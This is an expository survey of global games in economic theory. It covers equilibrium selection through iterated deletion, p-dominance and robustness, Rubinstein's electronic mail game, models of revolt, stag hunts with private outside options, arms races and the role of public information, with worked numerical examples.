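Because of complementarity, an action that is a best reply to any surviving plan is also a best reply to one of the two most extreme surviving plans, so each round of the proof needs to check only those two. Monotonicity in the state makes the extreme plans cutoff strategies, and the dominance regions provide the cutoffs for round 1. Continuity ensures that, over the rounds, each cutoff converges to a signal at which a player is indifferent if everyone else uses that signal as a cutoff. That player holds the uniform belief, so the signal must be θ*.

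The continuity condition allows a project that pays nothing until a required share of players join, because at any given signal its payoff jumps at only one value of l.

Morris and Shin then drop the flat prior and let payoffs depend on the true state instead of the player's own signal, and the result holds approximately. For any margin, however small, sufficiently accurate signals ensure that every surviving strategy prescribes the safe action below θ* and the risky action above it, except within that margin of θ*. This version also requires the dominated action in a dominance region to be worse by at least some fixed amount, and the signal errors to have a finite average.

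Therefore, only the safe action survives at signals below θ*, and both actions survive at θ*. In the linear game, θ* = s + ½.

Economists still use the approach to decide which equilibrium a policy model should predict. *Multiple equilibria?* (Anand and König, 2026), a practical guide published by Germany's central bank, starts with a regime change game with identical players and then extends it.

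### When a condition fails

Bank runs break complementarity because, once a bank can't pay everyone in full, each further withdrawal leaves less for the others who withdraw and so reduces the gain from withdrawing. Morris and Shin show that if, at θ* itself, the gain from an action falls as more people take it, some distribution of errors will stop θ* from being an equilibrium cutoff.

Part of the result still holds if the gain changes sign only once, from negative when few others join to positive when many do, and if a higher signal is always stronger evidence of a higher state. There is then exactly one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same cutoff, and the cutoff is θ*. There may also be equilibria in which players follow a more complicated rule. Goldstein and Pauzner ruled these out in their bank-run model, where the errors are uniformly distributed, but Morris and Shin did not know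 whether they can be ruled out for other distributions.

The single crossing fails if the average gain is zero over a whole range of signals. Suppose a hare is worth exactly half a stag at every state in some range. The lower bound then stops at the bottom of the range and the upper bound stops at the top, and both actions survive for signals in between.

Several cutoffs can also appear when players at the cutoff don't hold the uniform belief. Morris and Yildiz (2016), in *Crises*, study investors whose returns combine a common shock with a personal one. An investor's *rank belief* is the probability that another investor's return is lower. If the safe payoff is zero, an investor can be indifferent at a cutoff only if the return there equals the rank belief. More than one return may meet this condition. Only the safe action survives below the lowest of these cutoffs, only the risky action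 survives above the highest, and both survive in between.

Morris and Yildiz assume that very large shocks are nearly always common to all investors. An investor who suffers a large loss therefore learns little about whether others did better or worse, and the rank belief returns to about ½. Only the risk-dominant action then survives, even if both actions would survive at the same return after a small shock. After a sudden fall, the safe action can thus be the only one that survives at a return where both would have survived if investors had expected it.

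If the upper dominance region is missing, the deletion from above never starts, and everyone may play safe whatever their signal.

### How strong an equilibrium has to be

We can also find out what survives by measuring how much confidence in the others each equilibrium requires. An equilibrium is *p-dominant* if each player's action in it is a best reply whenever the player assigns probability at least p to the others playing their parts. A lower p means a stronger equilibrium. In the stag hunt with a hare worth 6 and a stag worth 10, stag hunting is 0.6-dominant and hare hunting is 0.4-dominant. In a game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk dominant if it is ½-dominant.

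The spread of hare hunting shows why ½ matters. Suppose hunters always chase hares when their signal is below k, and above k they face the payoffs 10 and 6. With σ = 0.1, a hunter whose signal is up to 0.036 above k thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that the other's signal is below k, which is enough to choose hare. The boundary therefore moves up by 0.036, and the argument repeats for as long as the payoffs stay the same. If a hare is worth only 4, hare hunting is 0.6-dominant. Even a hunter exactly at k thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the other's signal is below k, so hare hunting never begins to spread.

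Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, turned this into a general test that also covers games with more than two actions. The *belief potential* measures how high p can be while a chain of this kind still reaches every state. They proved that an equilibrium is the only one left if it is p-dominant for some p below the belief potential. In the hunters' case, the belief potential is ½.

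*Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) uses p-dominance to drop several of the five conditions. It needs a dominance region at only one end, doesn't require the risky action to improve with the state, and allows some players to prefer the opposite of what the others do. But its requirement on p tightens as the group grows. In a group of ten, for example, a player may assign only a 1 in 10 chance to all the others having lower signals. The requirement is looser if players think of the others as a few blocs, each with a single signal.

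Park and Smyrniotis (2026), in *Two-Player Binary Global Games without Dominance Solvable States*, go further for games with two players and two actions. They find cases where the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected even though iterated deletion would not settle the game at any state if everyone knew the state. Payoffs in these games jump at certain states, and uncertainty about which side of a jump the other player's signal is on can be enough to give a player a strictly dominant action.

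The analysis so far assumes a particular kind of private information. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, allow any kind. They call an equilibrium *robust* if every game with private information whose payoffs almost always match the original game's has an equilibrium in which players almost always act as they do in the original equilibrium. Even a strict equilibrium that is the game's only equilibrium may not be robust. Kajii and Morris proved that an equilibrium is robust if it is p-dominant with a threshold pᵢ for each player i and the thresholds add up to at most 1. Hare hunting in the two-player example is therefore robust, since 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

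With three hunters the test can be inconclusive. In the earlier example, where all three must hunt stag to win 1 each and a hare is worth 0.35, each hunter's threshold is 0.35 for stag hunting and 0.65 for hare hunting. The thresholds add up to 1.05 for stag and 1.95 for hare, so neither action passes, although iterated deletion leaves only hare hunting.

Morris and Shin report a theorem by Takashi Ui that identifies the robust outcome. If everyone starts out hunting hare and the hunters switch to stag one at a time, the first two each lose 0.35 by switching and the last gains 0.65, for a total of −0.05. In any symmetric game with two actions, a running total of this kind describes every player's incentives, and the outcome with the highest total is robust. Here that outcome is everyone hunting hare, which has a total of zero. For a hare worth s, the total after all three switches is 1 −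 3s, which is positive only if s is below one third, the same boundary that deletion gives. The two methods agree because the sum of the gains from the three switches is three times their average under the uniform belief.

Players may also have unequal safe payoffs. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2009), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, analyze a joint product whose quantity equals the smallest contribution. Given two possible levels of contribution, players choose the higher one when their ratios of extra cost to extra benefit sum to less than 1. If hunters win 1 each only when all of them hunt the stag, each hunter's ratio is the value of the hare they give up. Three hunters with hares worth 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 hunt the stag, because the sum is 0.9. If any one of the hares were worth 0.2 more, the sum would be 1.1 and all three would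 hunt hare.

### Survival in terms of beliefs

Few people in real coordination problems receive a number with a normally distributed error, and critics of global games have objected that nobody knows what the "signals" are supposed to be. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, answer by describing survival purely in terms of what players believe. In the two-player linear game, suppose the players are Ann and Bob. The safe action survives for Ann if and only if all of the following hold:

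1. Ann's estimate of θ − s is at most 1.
2. Ann's estimate of θ − s is at most the probability she gives to Bob's meeting condition 1.
3. Ann's estimate of θ − s is at most the probability she gives to Bob's meeting condition 2.

The list continues in the same way without end. The conditions for the risky action are the mirror image.

Endless lists like this one explain why very accurate signals don't bring back the two equilibria of the game with common knowledge. Morris and Shin's survey has an example with s = 0 in which both players have a signal of 0.4. If σ is 0.01, both are at least 90 percent sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 90 percent sure that both are at least 90 percent sure of it, and so on for 11 levels, but not for 12. If it were common knowledge that θ is above 0.2, taking the risk together would be an equilibrium. With these signals, only the safe action survives iterated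 deletion. A smaller σ adds levels, but their number stays finite, and common knowledge requires infinitely many.

*Common belief foundations of global games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) attributes the single survivor to near-certainty about rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability they give to being the more optimistic player. Every player must be nearly certain of each player's rank belief, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on. In the standard model the rank belief is ½, which gives the cutoff s + ½. If everyone were certain that each player's rank belief was 0.7, players would be more cautious. The cutoff would rise to s + 0.7, because a player at the cutoff would expect the other to play safe with probability 0.7.

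The 2007 paper also shows that, for a project that needs a minimum share of investors, a single cutoff can remain even when rank beliefs aren't constant. This happens if players with higher signals think they rank lower, like a student who takes a high mark as a sign that the test was easy.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about ranks. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2007 that other small departures from common knowledge can also leave a single outcome, which may differ from this one. The argument for s + ½ is therefore only as strong as the reasons to think that people in the situation at hand have little idea how their view compares with everyone else's.

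### A third action

Basteck and colleagues study which equilibrium is selected in games with complementarities when players have more than two actions and very accurate signals. The selection depends only on the payoffs at the true state and the distribution of the signal errors, and not on the prior, the payoffs in other states or the distance to the dominance regions. A game is *noise independent* if the selection doesn't depend on the distribution of the errors either. Sometimes the number of players and actions is enough to establish this.

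| Game with complementarities | Noise independent? |
|---|---|
| Two players, two actions each | Always |
| Two players, one of whom has only two actions | Always |
| Any number of identical players, two actions | Always |
| Two identical players, three actions | Always |
| Two identical players, four actions | Not always |
| Three identical players, three actions | Not always |
| Two different players, three actions each | Not always |
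| Three or more different players, two actions each | Not always |

"Identical" here refers to payoffs. A two-action game among players with identical payoffs has the same cutoff even when their signals differ greatly in accuracy. This can change when payoffs are unequal. Morris and Shin mention a model of currency attacks with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on whose signals are more informative.

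A larger game is also noise independent if it breaks up into smaller noise-independent games whose results all point towards the same outcome. Basteck and colleagues apply this to a game with three lenders. Each lender either lends a firm one unit of cash or keeps it and has 1 for certain.

| Payoff to a lender | Neither of the others lends | In between | At least one other lends unsecured and both lend |
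|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cash | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secured loan | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Unsecured loan | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |

Suppose first that secured loans don't exist. Under the uniform belief, it is equally likely that none, one or both of the others lend, so an unsecured loan is worth (0 + 0.67 + 2)/3, or about 0.89. That is less than 1, so everyone keeps the cash.

Keeping the cash no longer survives once lenders can also make secured loans, even though nobody ends up making one. Compared with keeping the cash, a secured loan is worth (0.67 + 1.33 + 1.33)/3, about 1.11, so lenders prefer it. When the others choose between secured and unsecured loans, a secured loan is worth about 1.44 and an unsecured loan is worth (0.67 + 2 + 2)/3, about 1.56, so everyone ends up making unsecured loans.

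A second risky project can have the opposite effect. *Multidimensional global games and some applications* (Vonnák, 2018) studies many players who choose between a safe action and two risky projects, A and B. Each project has its own state, and players have a signal about each. Joining B does not help those who join A.

If A were the only project, its cutoff would be s + ½. When B is also available, A's cutoff depends on the player's signal about B, and it is always above s + ½, even for players whose signal about B is so bad that they would never choose B. With A alone, a player at a cutoff of s + ½ expected half of the others to join A, but some of those with high signals about A now have even better signals about B and join B instead. So some players who would take either project if it were the only one play safe when both are available.

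The lenders' game differs because a secured loan also helps the firm, which makes an unsecured loan less risky. In Vonnák's game, the new option draws away the players whose participation makes the risk worthwhile. Merging A and B into one project with the average of the two states removes the problem, and players then join when the average of their two signals exceeds s + ½. Vonnák applies the model to oil sellers, who might give up the dollar if there were one alternative currency for their contracts but keep it if there were two.

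Vonnák's proof that there is only one equilibrium of this kind requires a lot of noise. If the errors about A and B are independent and equally large, their standard deviation has to be above about 0.85. For comparison, the range of states in which a single project has two equilibria under common knowledge is only 1 wide. The proof therefore doesn't cover accurate signals, the case that most results about global games describe.

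## When everyone takes the safe action whatever their signal

Iterated deletion works inwards from both ends only if very high signals make the risky action best whatever the others do. Many joint projects have no such signals. A coup that needs two officers fails if only one of them acts, no matter how good the new government would be. The range of such signals, called the upper dominance region, can also disappear when earlier decisions determine the payoffs. *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (Chassang, 2007) considers a manager who chooses how much to invest before two workers decide whether to cooperate, and notes that the usual assumption about dominance regions might fail in such games.

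If acting alone never pays, everyone playing safe is always an equilibrium. Sometimes it is the only one.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players who never coordinate on a profitable but risky action, although each knows that coordinating would benefit them both, knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players are Lizzi and Joanna, and the state is "ordinary" with probability 0.51 and "favorable" with probability 0.49. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

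| Payoff to you | The other is cautious | The other takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state: you are cautious | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary state: you take the risk | −4 | 0 |
| Favorable state: you are cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Favorable state: you take the risk | −4 | 2 |

Only Lizzi observes the state. If it is favorable, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms the message, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses an action.

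1. If Lizzi's computer sent no messages, she knows that the state is ordinary. Caution pays at least as much as the risk whatever Joanna does, so Lizzi is cautious.
2. If Joanna's computer sent none, either the state is ordinary or Lizzi's first message got lost. Joanna gives the ordinary state a probability of about 99 percent. Caution then pays at least 1.98 on average and the risk at most about −3.9, so Joanna is cautious.
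3. If Lizzi's computer sent exactly one message, she knows that the state is favorable. But either her message got lost, in which case Joanna's computer sent none, or Joanna's confirmation did. Lizzi thinks the first case slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, and in that case Joanna is cautious. Even if Joanna would take the risk in the other case, Lizzi expects about −1 from the risk and 0 from caution.
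4. If Joanna's computer sent exactly one message, she faces the same odds about whether Lizzi's computer sent one message or two. She is cautious too.

The same argument applies by induction to any number of messages. In the favorable state the computers exchange about 100 messages on average, yet the players behave as if none had been sent.

From step 3 on, a player always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other is one message behind. This belief rules out the risk if and only if the loss from acting alone is at least 1 − ε times the gain from acting together, where ε is the chance of losing a message. Caution is then risk dominant in the favorable state, or very nearly so. If the loss were 1 instead of 4, Lizzi could expect up to 0.49 from the risk in step 3, and there would be an equilibrium in which each player takes the risk whenever their computer has sent at least one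 message.

The cautious action here isn't strictly safe, because its payoff in the ordinary state is 2 or 0, depending on what the other player does. It is safe only in the favorable state, where its payoff is always 0. The argument would also work if the cautious action had a payoff of 0 in both states and the risky action always lost money in the ordinary state.

The result depends partly on the odd way in which the computers communicate. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, finds that it survives more realistic timing of the messages. It also survives with more than two players if they hold public meetings that never include everyone. But in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can take the risk if messages fail rarely enough.

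To see why, suppose the mediator sends each player one message when the state is favorable. A player who receives it believes the other has too with probability 1 − ε, rather than about one half as in the e-mail game. With the payoffs above, the risk is then worth taking if ε is at most one third. The players know much less about each other's knowledge than after 100 e-mails, but neither has reason to think that the other has received fewer messages.

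### A payoff that takes two

The e-mail game rules out the risky action, but in a model of protest by Mehdi Shadmehr and Dan Bernhardt, risk-taking remains possible if a player who acts alone loses little enough. Their *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs* (2011) introduced the model, and their *Monotone and Bounded Interval Equilibria in a Coordination Game with Information Aggregation* later generalized it.

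Two citizens each decide whether to revolt. If both do, each gets θ, the unknown value of the new regime. Otherwise the old regime survives and each gets s, except that a citizen who revolts alone gets s − μ. Each citizen has a private signal of θ. The safe action is to stay at home.

Unlike in the basic model, a citizen who takes the risk alone gets the same payoff, s − μ, however high θ is. A citizen who is sure that the other will stay at home is therefore better off staying at home too, whatever their signal, so an all-safe equilibrium always exists.

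There may also be threshold equilibria. If both citizens use the cutoff k, a citizen whose signal is exactly k must be indifferent, so

P × (E − s) = (1 − P) × μ,

where P is the probability that the other citizen's signal is above k, and E is the expected value of θ given that it is.

E reflects what the other citizen knows. A revolt succeeds only if the other citizen's signal is encouraging enough for them to join too, so someone with a mildly discouraging signal may still revolt. Suppose θ is normally distributed around 0, and θ and both errors have a standard deviation of 1. If s = 0 and μ = 0.1, the lower of the two cutoffs is −0.41. A citizen with a signal of −0.3 estimates θ at −0.15 from that signal alone, which is worse than the status quo, but still revolts because the signal is above the cutoff.

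Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove that threshold equilibria exist if the penalty μ is below a limit μ* and don't exist if it is above. For the normal distributions above and s = 0, solving the equation gives a μ* of about 0.49.

| Penalty for revolting alone (μ) | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.41 | 4.61 |
| 0.30 | −0.06 | 2.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.23 | 2.07 |
| 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | None | None |

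*Cutoffs when s = 0 and the state and both errors have a standard deviation of 1*

A high enough penalty can stop citizens from revolting whatever their signal. In the basic model, a higher penalty only raises the cutoff, because a player at any cutoff expects half of the others to have higher signals. Here the citizens know that θ is usually close to 0, so a citizen with a very high signal suspects that it is partly luck and that the other's signal is lower. A citizen with a signal of 1 thinks there is a 34 percent chance that the other's is higher. The chance falls to 21 percent at a signal of 2 and 5 percent at a signal of 4.

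The reward for a successful revolt rises with the cutoff, but not fast enough to make up for this. The probability of success times the reward peaks at about 0.34, at a cutoff near 1.5, while the probability of revolting alone keeps rising towards 1. Once the penalty is large enough, the best reply to any cutoff is a higher one, so no cutoff can be an equilibrium. Shadmehr and Bernhardt's proof covers any distribution for which the probability of success times the reward stays bounded.

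Participation drops abruptly to zero when the penalty passes the limit. At the lower cutoff, a citizen revolts about 30 percent of the time when μ is 0.48 and still about a quarter of the time at the limit.

As the penalty μ increases, the lower cutoff rises, so citizens revolt less often, as one would expect. The higher cutoff falls, which would mean that harsher punishment encourages revolt. But Shadmehr and Bernhardt point out that the equilibrium with the higher cutoff is unstable. If a citizen expects the other to use a cutoff slightly below it, the best reply is a lower cutoff still, and continued adjustment leads to the lower equilibrium cutoff. Starting slightly above it, adjustment goes the other way until nobody revolts. The higher cutoff is better understood as the boundary between expectations that lead to some revolt and those that lead to none. A larger penalty lowers this boundary,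 so less pessimism is needed for everyone to end up staying at home.

A higher safe payoff works in the same direction. Shadmehr and Bernhardt note in *When Can Citizen Communication Hinder Successful Revolution?* that citizens never revolt if there is any penalty and the status quo is good enough. With μ = 0.3, the lower cutoff rises from −0.06 to 1.19 as s rises from 0 to 0.4. The cutoff rises about three times as much as s, whereas in the basic model the two rise by the same amount. When s is above about 0.45, the cutoff disappears.

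The limit also depends on how accurate the signals are. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, μ* is about 3.2 instead of 0.49, because a citizen with a high signal has less reason to attribute it to error. As the errors shrink towards zero, the lower cutoff approaches s + μ, the state at which revolting becomes risk dominant. A global game with two dominance regions would select the same cutoff. Here, though, the all-safe equilibrium remains, so the theory doesn't predict which of the two equilibria the citizens will play.

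The number of threshold equilibria also depends on the distributions. With normal distributions, there are two below the limit. With logistic distributions, which make extreme values more common, there is only one when the penalty is small.

### Taking the risk only after middling news

Shadmehr and Bernhardt also find equilibria in which citizens revolt when their signals are moderately good but not when they are very good. They call these *bounded interval equilibria*, because each citizen revolts only if their signal lies between two finite numbers.

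In the worked example, μ is 1, a citizen who stays at home while the other revolts gets −5, and the distributions are the normal ones above. Each citizen revolts if the signal is between −9.98 and −1.88. A citizen with a signal of −1.88 thinks there is a 22 percent chance that the other's signal is in this interval, and would gain about 3.5 from a joint revolt, which just makes up for the 78 percent chance of losing 1 by revolting alone. A citizen with a signal of 0 would gain more from a joint revolt, about 4.2, but thinks there is only a 6 percent chance that the other's signal is low enough. So this citizen stays at home, and the fear of revolting alone after good news is self-fulfilling.

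The citizens revolt at only about 9 percent of the signals they might receive, even though the average new regime would be worth 0 and the old one is worth far less. The same game also has a threshold equilibrium, with a cutoff of about −10, in which they nearly always revolt.

Bounded interval equilibria are harder to sustain than threshold equilibria. They exist only if a threshold equilibrium does, and as the penalty rises, they disappear before it reaches μ*. With normal distributions, they also require the status quo to be worse than the average new regime, and they vanish as the signals become very accurate. Shadmehr and Bernhardt show that players take the risk less often in any bounded interval equilibrium than in the threshold equilibrium with the lowest cutoff. When the players succeed, the regime they get is worse on average than one drawn at random.

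An upper dominance region rules out equilibria in which everyone always plays safe, but equilibria without a single cutoff can remain. Shadmehr and Bernhardt construct a game with dominance regions at both ends in which players take the risk if their signals are between −5 and 0 or above 5, and play safe otherwise. The signal errors in that example are as large as the variation in the state, whereas a single cutoff usually results when signals are accurate.

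### Outside options that only their owners know

So far, the players have been unsure about a state that affects them all. They may instead know their own outside option and be unsure about the other player's. *Stag Hunt with unknown outside options* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zhao, 2020) studies this case. Each of two players either cooperates or leaves. Cooperating pays 1 if the other player also cooperates and 0 otherwise. Leaving pays the player's outside option, d. The two players' options are independent draws from the same distribution, and F(d) is the probability that an option is at most d. In the full model, a player who leaves also gets a small bonus if the other cooperates, but the simplest case sets this bonus to zero.

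A player with option d cooperates if the chance that the other cooperates is at least d. If the other cooperates whenever their own option is below some cutoff, that chance is F at the cutoff. An equilibrium cutoff therefore satisfies

d = F(d).

Suppose the options are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.2, so that F(d) = d/1.2. Players with options above 1 leave whatever they expect, and they make up one sixth of the population. The others would all prefer mutual cooperation to their own option, but deletion removes them too:

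- A player now knows that the other cooperates with probability at most 5/6, so cooperating is worth at most 0.83. Everyone with an option above 0.83 leaves.
- The other player then cooperates with probability at most 0.83/1.2, or 0.69. Everyone with an option above 0.69 leaves.
- The next bounds are 0.58, 0.48 and 0.40. Each is the previous one divided by 1.2, so they shrink towards zero.

F(d) is less than d except at d = 0, so zero is the only solution of d = F(d). Everyone leaves except a player whose outside option is worth exactly zero. The average payoff is 0.60, compared with about 0.88 if everyone with an outside option below 1 cooperated.

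If the options ranged from 0 to 1.01, only about 1 percent of players, rather than one in six, would have a dominant reason to leave. The deletion would still end at zero, but more slowly, taking about 70 rounds to bring the bound below one half. If the options ranged from 0 to exactly 1, every cutoff between 0 and 1 would be an equilibrium. If they ranged only up to 0.9, there would be two equilibria, one in which everyone cooperates and one in which everyone leaves.

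A group of players with poor outside options can stop the unraveling. Suppose two thirds of the players have options spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the rest have options spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. One player in six still has an option above 1. The bound again falls from 1 to 0.83, but then only to 0.78 and 0.76, and it settles at 0.75, where F crosses the diagonal. There is now an equilibrium in which three quarters of the players cooperate. Everyone leaving is still an equilibrium, but it is fragile. If each player expected even a few of those with the worst options to cooperate, slightly more would want to cooperate, and so on until the share reached 0.75.

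This also explains why van Damme and Carlsson's hunters could keep hunting in small groups when they met hares independently. Independence alone doesn't protect cooperation. Cooperation could survive there because each hunter had either a hare to chase or an option worth 0.6, with no intermediate values through which worry about the others could spread.

### Arms races

The same mechanism can start an arms race. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. Each would like both to refrain. Only a country's own government knows its cost of building, c. A country that refrains while the other builds suffers a loss, and one that builds while the other refrains gets a small gain. Refraining is the risky action, and building is nearly safe because the other country's choice changes its payoff only by the small gain.

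A country whose cost is below the small gain builds whatever it expects its rival to do. Countries with slightly higher costs build because they might be facing one of those, and this makes building attractive at still higher costs. Baliga and Sjöström show that every country builds under their *multiplier condition*. The condition requires that, for every cost c, the probability that the rival's cost is at most c, multiplied by the loss from being the only one unarmed, is at least c.

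Suppose that loss is 1, the small gain is 0.01 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. Building is a dominant strategy for only 1 country in 80. In the next round of reasoning, countries with costs up to about 0.022 build, and in the one after that, countries with costs up to about 0.038 do. After 15 rounds every country builds, so an arms race is certain.

The contagion stops if low costs are rare enough. Suppose the probability that a country's cost is at most c is (c/0.8)², and everything else is unchanged. The contagion stops at a cost of about 0.0102, barely above the small gain where it started. Fewer than 1 country in 5,000 builds in this equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which every country builds.

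In Jelnov and colleagues' game, everyone leaves when F lies below the diagonal, whereas here everyone builds when F lies on or above a line. The conditions are consistent despite pointing in opposite directions, because leaving is attractive when d is high and building is attractive when c is low.

Both results depend on a lot of uncertainty about the other player. If nearly all countries had costs close to some known number, the multiplier condition would fail and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. The global games result instead depends on players having almost perfect information. Baliga and Sjöström explain that the two routes to a single outcome differ in how the players' types are related. In a global game a player's own signal is strong evidence about the other's, while in the arms race it is no evidence.

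Refraining is not a dominant strategy for any country in the 2004 model. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, add countries for which it is, and find that they start a second spiral, toward refraining. A country that would nearly always refrain is reassured by the chance that its rival is one that always does, and this reassures slightly more hostile countries in turn. If the countries' types are spread widely enough, the two spirals meet at a single cutoff.

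Suppose a country's hostility is evenly spread between −1.5 and 0.5, and that it arms if its hostility plus the probability that its rival arms is above zero. A quarter of countries always arm and a quarter never do. The only equilibrium cutoff is −0.5, so half of all countries arm. In the 2004 model, fear spreads to everyone because there are no countries that never arm.

### A second meeting, and talk

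The unraveling result assumes that players meet only once and can't communicate. Jelnov and colleagues study players who may meet again with the same outside options. With options again uniform between 0 and 1.2, no bonus for leaving, and a 90 percent chance of a second meeting, their formula gives an equilibrium in which players with options below about 0.53 cooperate at the first meeting. That is 44 percent of players, compared with none if they could meet only once.

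Cooperating at the first meeting reveals a poor outside option, which makes the other player willing to cooperate at the second. A player with an option of 0.5 expects 0.44 from cooperating at the first meeting, 0.06 less than from leaving. But if the other player leaves, seeing this cooperation will lead them to cooperate at the second meeting, unless their option is above 1. This adds about 0.10 to the cooperating player's expected payoff, after allowing for the chance that there is no second meeting. If both players leave at the first meeting, each learns that the other has a good outside option, and both leave again.

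In this equilibrium, both players cooperate in about 19 percent of first meetings and 54 percent of second meetings. When the options range only slightly above 1, even a small chance of meeting again can greatly increase cooperation. With options between 0 and 1.01 and a 10 percent chance of a second meeting, about 71 percent of players cooperate at the first. However, leaving at both meetings remains an equilibrium. The result also requires that the bonus for leaving while the other cooperates be small and that players meet the same partner again, unlike the options to exit or wait that a later section covers.

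Talking can help too, even though no one can enforce a promise. Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt seems to apply to the arms race, because every country wants its rival to refrain whatever it plans to do itself. If the tougher countries admitted to being tough and the rest claimed to be peaceful, the tougher ones would want to lie, and Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race would still be certain. They find a less obvious equilibrium that works, with two messages, Hawk and Dove, and three groups of countries:

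- *Normal* countries have high costs. They say Dove, and they refrain if the other also says Dove.
- *Very tough* countries have the lowest costs. They also say Dove, and they build anyway.
- *Fairly tough* countries have costs in between. They say Hawk.

If both players say Hawk, neither builds, because each has shown that it isn't tough enough to build regardless of what the other does. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build.

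Very tough countries say Dove because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. Normal countries say Dove because they would rather risk meeting a very tough country than get into arms races more often. Fairly tough countries care most about matching what the other does, so they say Hawk, which provokes most rivals but leaves no doubt about what any rival will do next.

A normal country that hears Dove also learns that its rival may be very tough but can't be fairly tough. With the fairly tough countries ruled out, fear can't spread through them from the toughest countries to the normal ones.

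The earlier example had costs up to 0.8, a loss of 1 and a small gain of 0.01. With these numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's equations put the boundaries between the groups at costs of about 0.12 and 0.17, so about 15 percent of countries are very tough, 7 percent are fairly tough and 78 percent are normal. With talk, both countries refrain in about 62 percent of encounters, compared with none without it. If the small gain is 0.001, both refrain in about 85 percent, and the figure approaches 100 percent as the gain shrinks further. Talk works only if the countries expect it to, since there is always another equilibrium in which they ignore the messages and all build.

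## How public, imprecise and ambiguous information changes the pull of the safe action

The cutoff s + ½ applies when players know nothing about the state before their private signals arrive, or when those signals are so accurate that earlier knowledge hardly matters. People usually share some information already, such as published statistics or a government announcement. Their private information may also be imprecise, or they may not know how precise it is. Each of these conditions affects how strongly a given safe payoff discourages players from taking the risky action.

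### A shared prior

Suppose all players start with the same belief about θ, a normal distribution with mean y and precision η (one divided by the variance). A higher η means that players already know more. The mean y can also represent a public signal. Each player then receives a private signal x, whose error has precision ξ.

A player's best estimate of the state is now a weighted average of the prior mean and the signal:

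E = (ηy + ξx)/(η + ξ).

The player expects the others' signals to be centered on E, not on x. If x is above y, then E is below x, so the player suspects that the signal was partly luck and that more than half of the others have lower ones. Morris and Shin show that players take the risk when their estimate is above a value E* that solves

E* = s + Φ(√γ(E* − y)), where γ = η²(η + ξ)/(ξ(η + 2ξ)).

The Φ term is the share of other players that a player at the cutoff expects to play safe. When private signals are very accurate, γ is close to zero, so the share is about ½ and the cutoff is again about s + ½. A player whose estimate is E* has received the signal E* + (η/ξ)(E* − y).

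Suppose s = 0.2, y = 0.6 and both precisions are 2. The cutoff is then a signal of 0.97. A player with this signal estimates the state at 0.78 and expects 58 percent of the others to play safe. With accurate signals, the cutoff would be 0.7.

| Precision of private signals (ξ) | Cutoff if y = 0.6 | Chance of taking the risk | Cutoff if y = 0.8 | Chance of taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | 0.70 | 44% | 0.70 | 56% |
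| 10 | 0.75 | 42% | 0.65 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 36% | 0.43 | 64% |
| 1 | 1.49 | 23% | −0.09 | 77% |

*Cutoffs for s = 0.2 and η = 2. The chance of taking the risk is an average over all the states that the prior allows.*

Less precise signals raise the cutoff in one case and lower it in the other. The direction depends on which action is better for a player who has no signal yet and holds the uniform belief about the others. This player expects y − ½ from the risky action and s from the safe one, so the risky action is better if y is above s + ½, which is 0.7 here. Imprecise signals favor this player's better action, which Ui calls the *ex-ante Laplacian* action.

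Imprecise signals can therefore make the size of the safe payoff matter much more. Suppose y = 0.8 and the safe payoff s rises from 0.2 to 0.4. With extremely accurate signals, the cutoff also rises by 0.2, and the chance of taking the risk falls from 56 to 44 percent. With less precise signals (ξ = 1), the cutoff rises from −0.09 to 1.69, and the chance falls from 77 to 23 percent.

### When several equilibria return

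If private signals are imprecise enough, there may again be more than one threshold equilibrium. The left side of the cutoff equation rises one for one with E*, while the right side rises at a rate of at most √(γ/2π). If γ is at most 2π, the two sides are equal at only one value of E*, and only the strategy with that cutoff survives iterated deletion. If γ is larger, they may be equal at three values when y is close enough to s + ½.

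For η = 2, γ reaches 2π when ξ is about 0.53. The errors in the private signals then have a standard deviation of about 1.38, nearly twice the prior's 0.71.

Suppose ξ is only 0.1, with s = 0.2 and y = 0.6. There are three equilibria, in which players take the risk if their estimate of the state is above 0.21, 0.53 or 1.20. They take it more than 99 percent of the time in the first equilibrium, 68 percent of the time in the second and about once in 20,000 cases in the third. There are several equilibria because players with poor private signals rely mostly on the prior, which they all share. Their estimates are therefore nearly the same, so each player can predict the others' almost as well as if everyone knew the state.

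For the equilibrium to stay unique, the precision of private signals must rise more than proportionally with the precision of public information. If η rises from 2 to 10, the critical value of ξ rises from 0.53 to about 10.5, and if η rises to 100, the critical value rises to about 840. Better public information can therefore bring back several equilibria even if nobody's private information gets worse.

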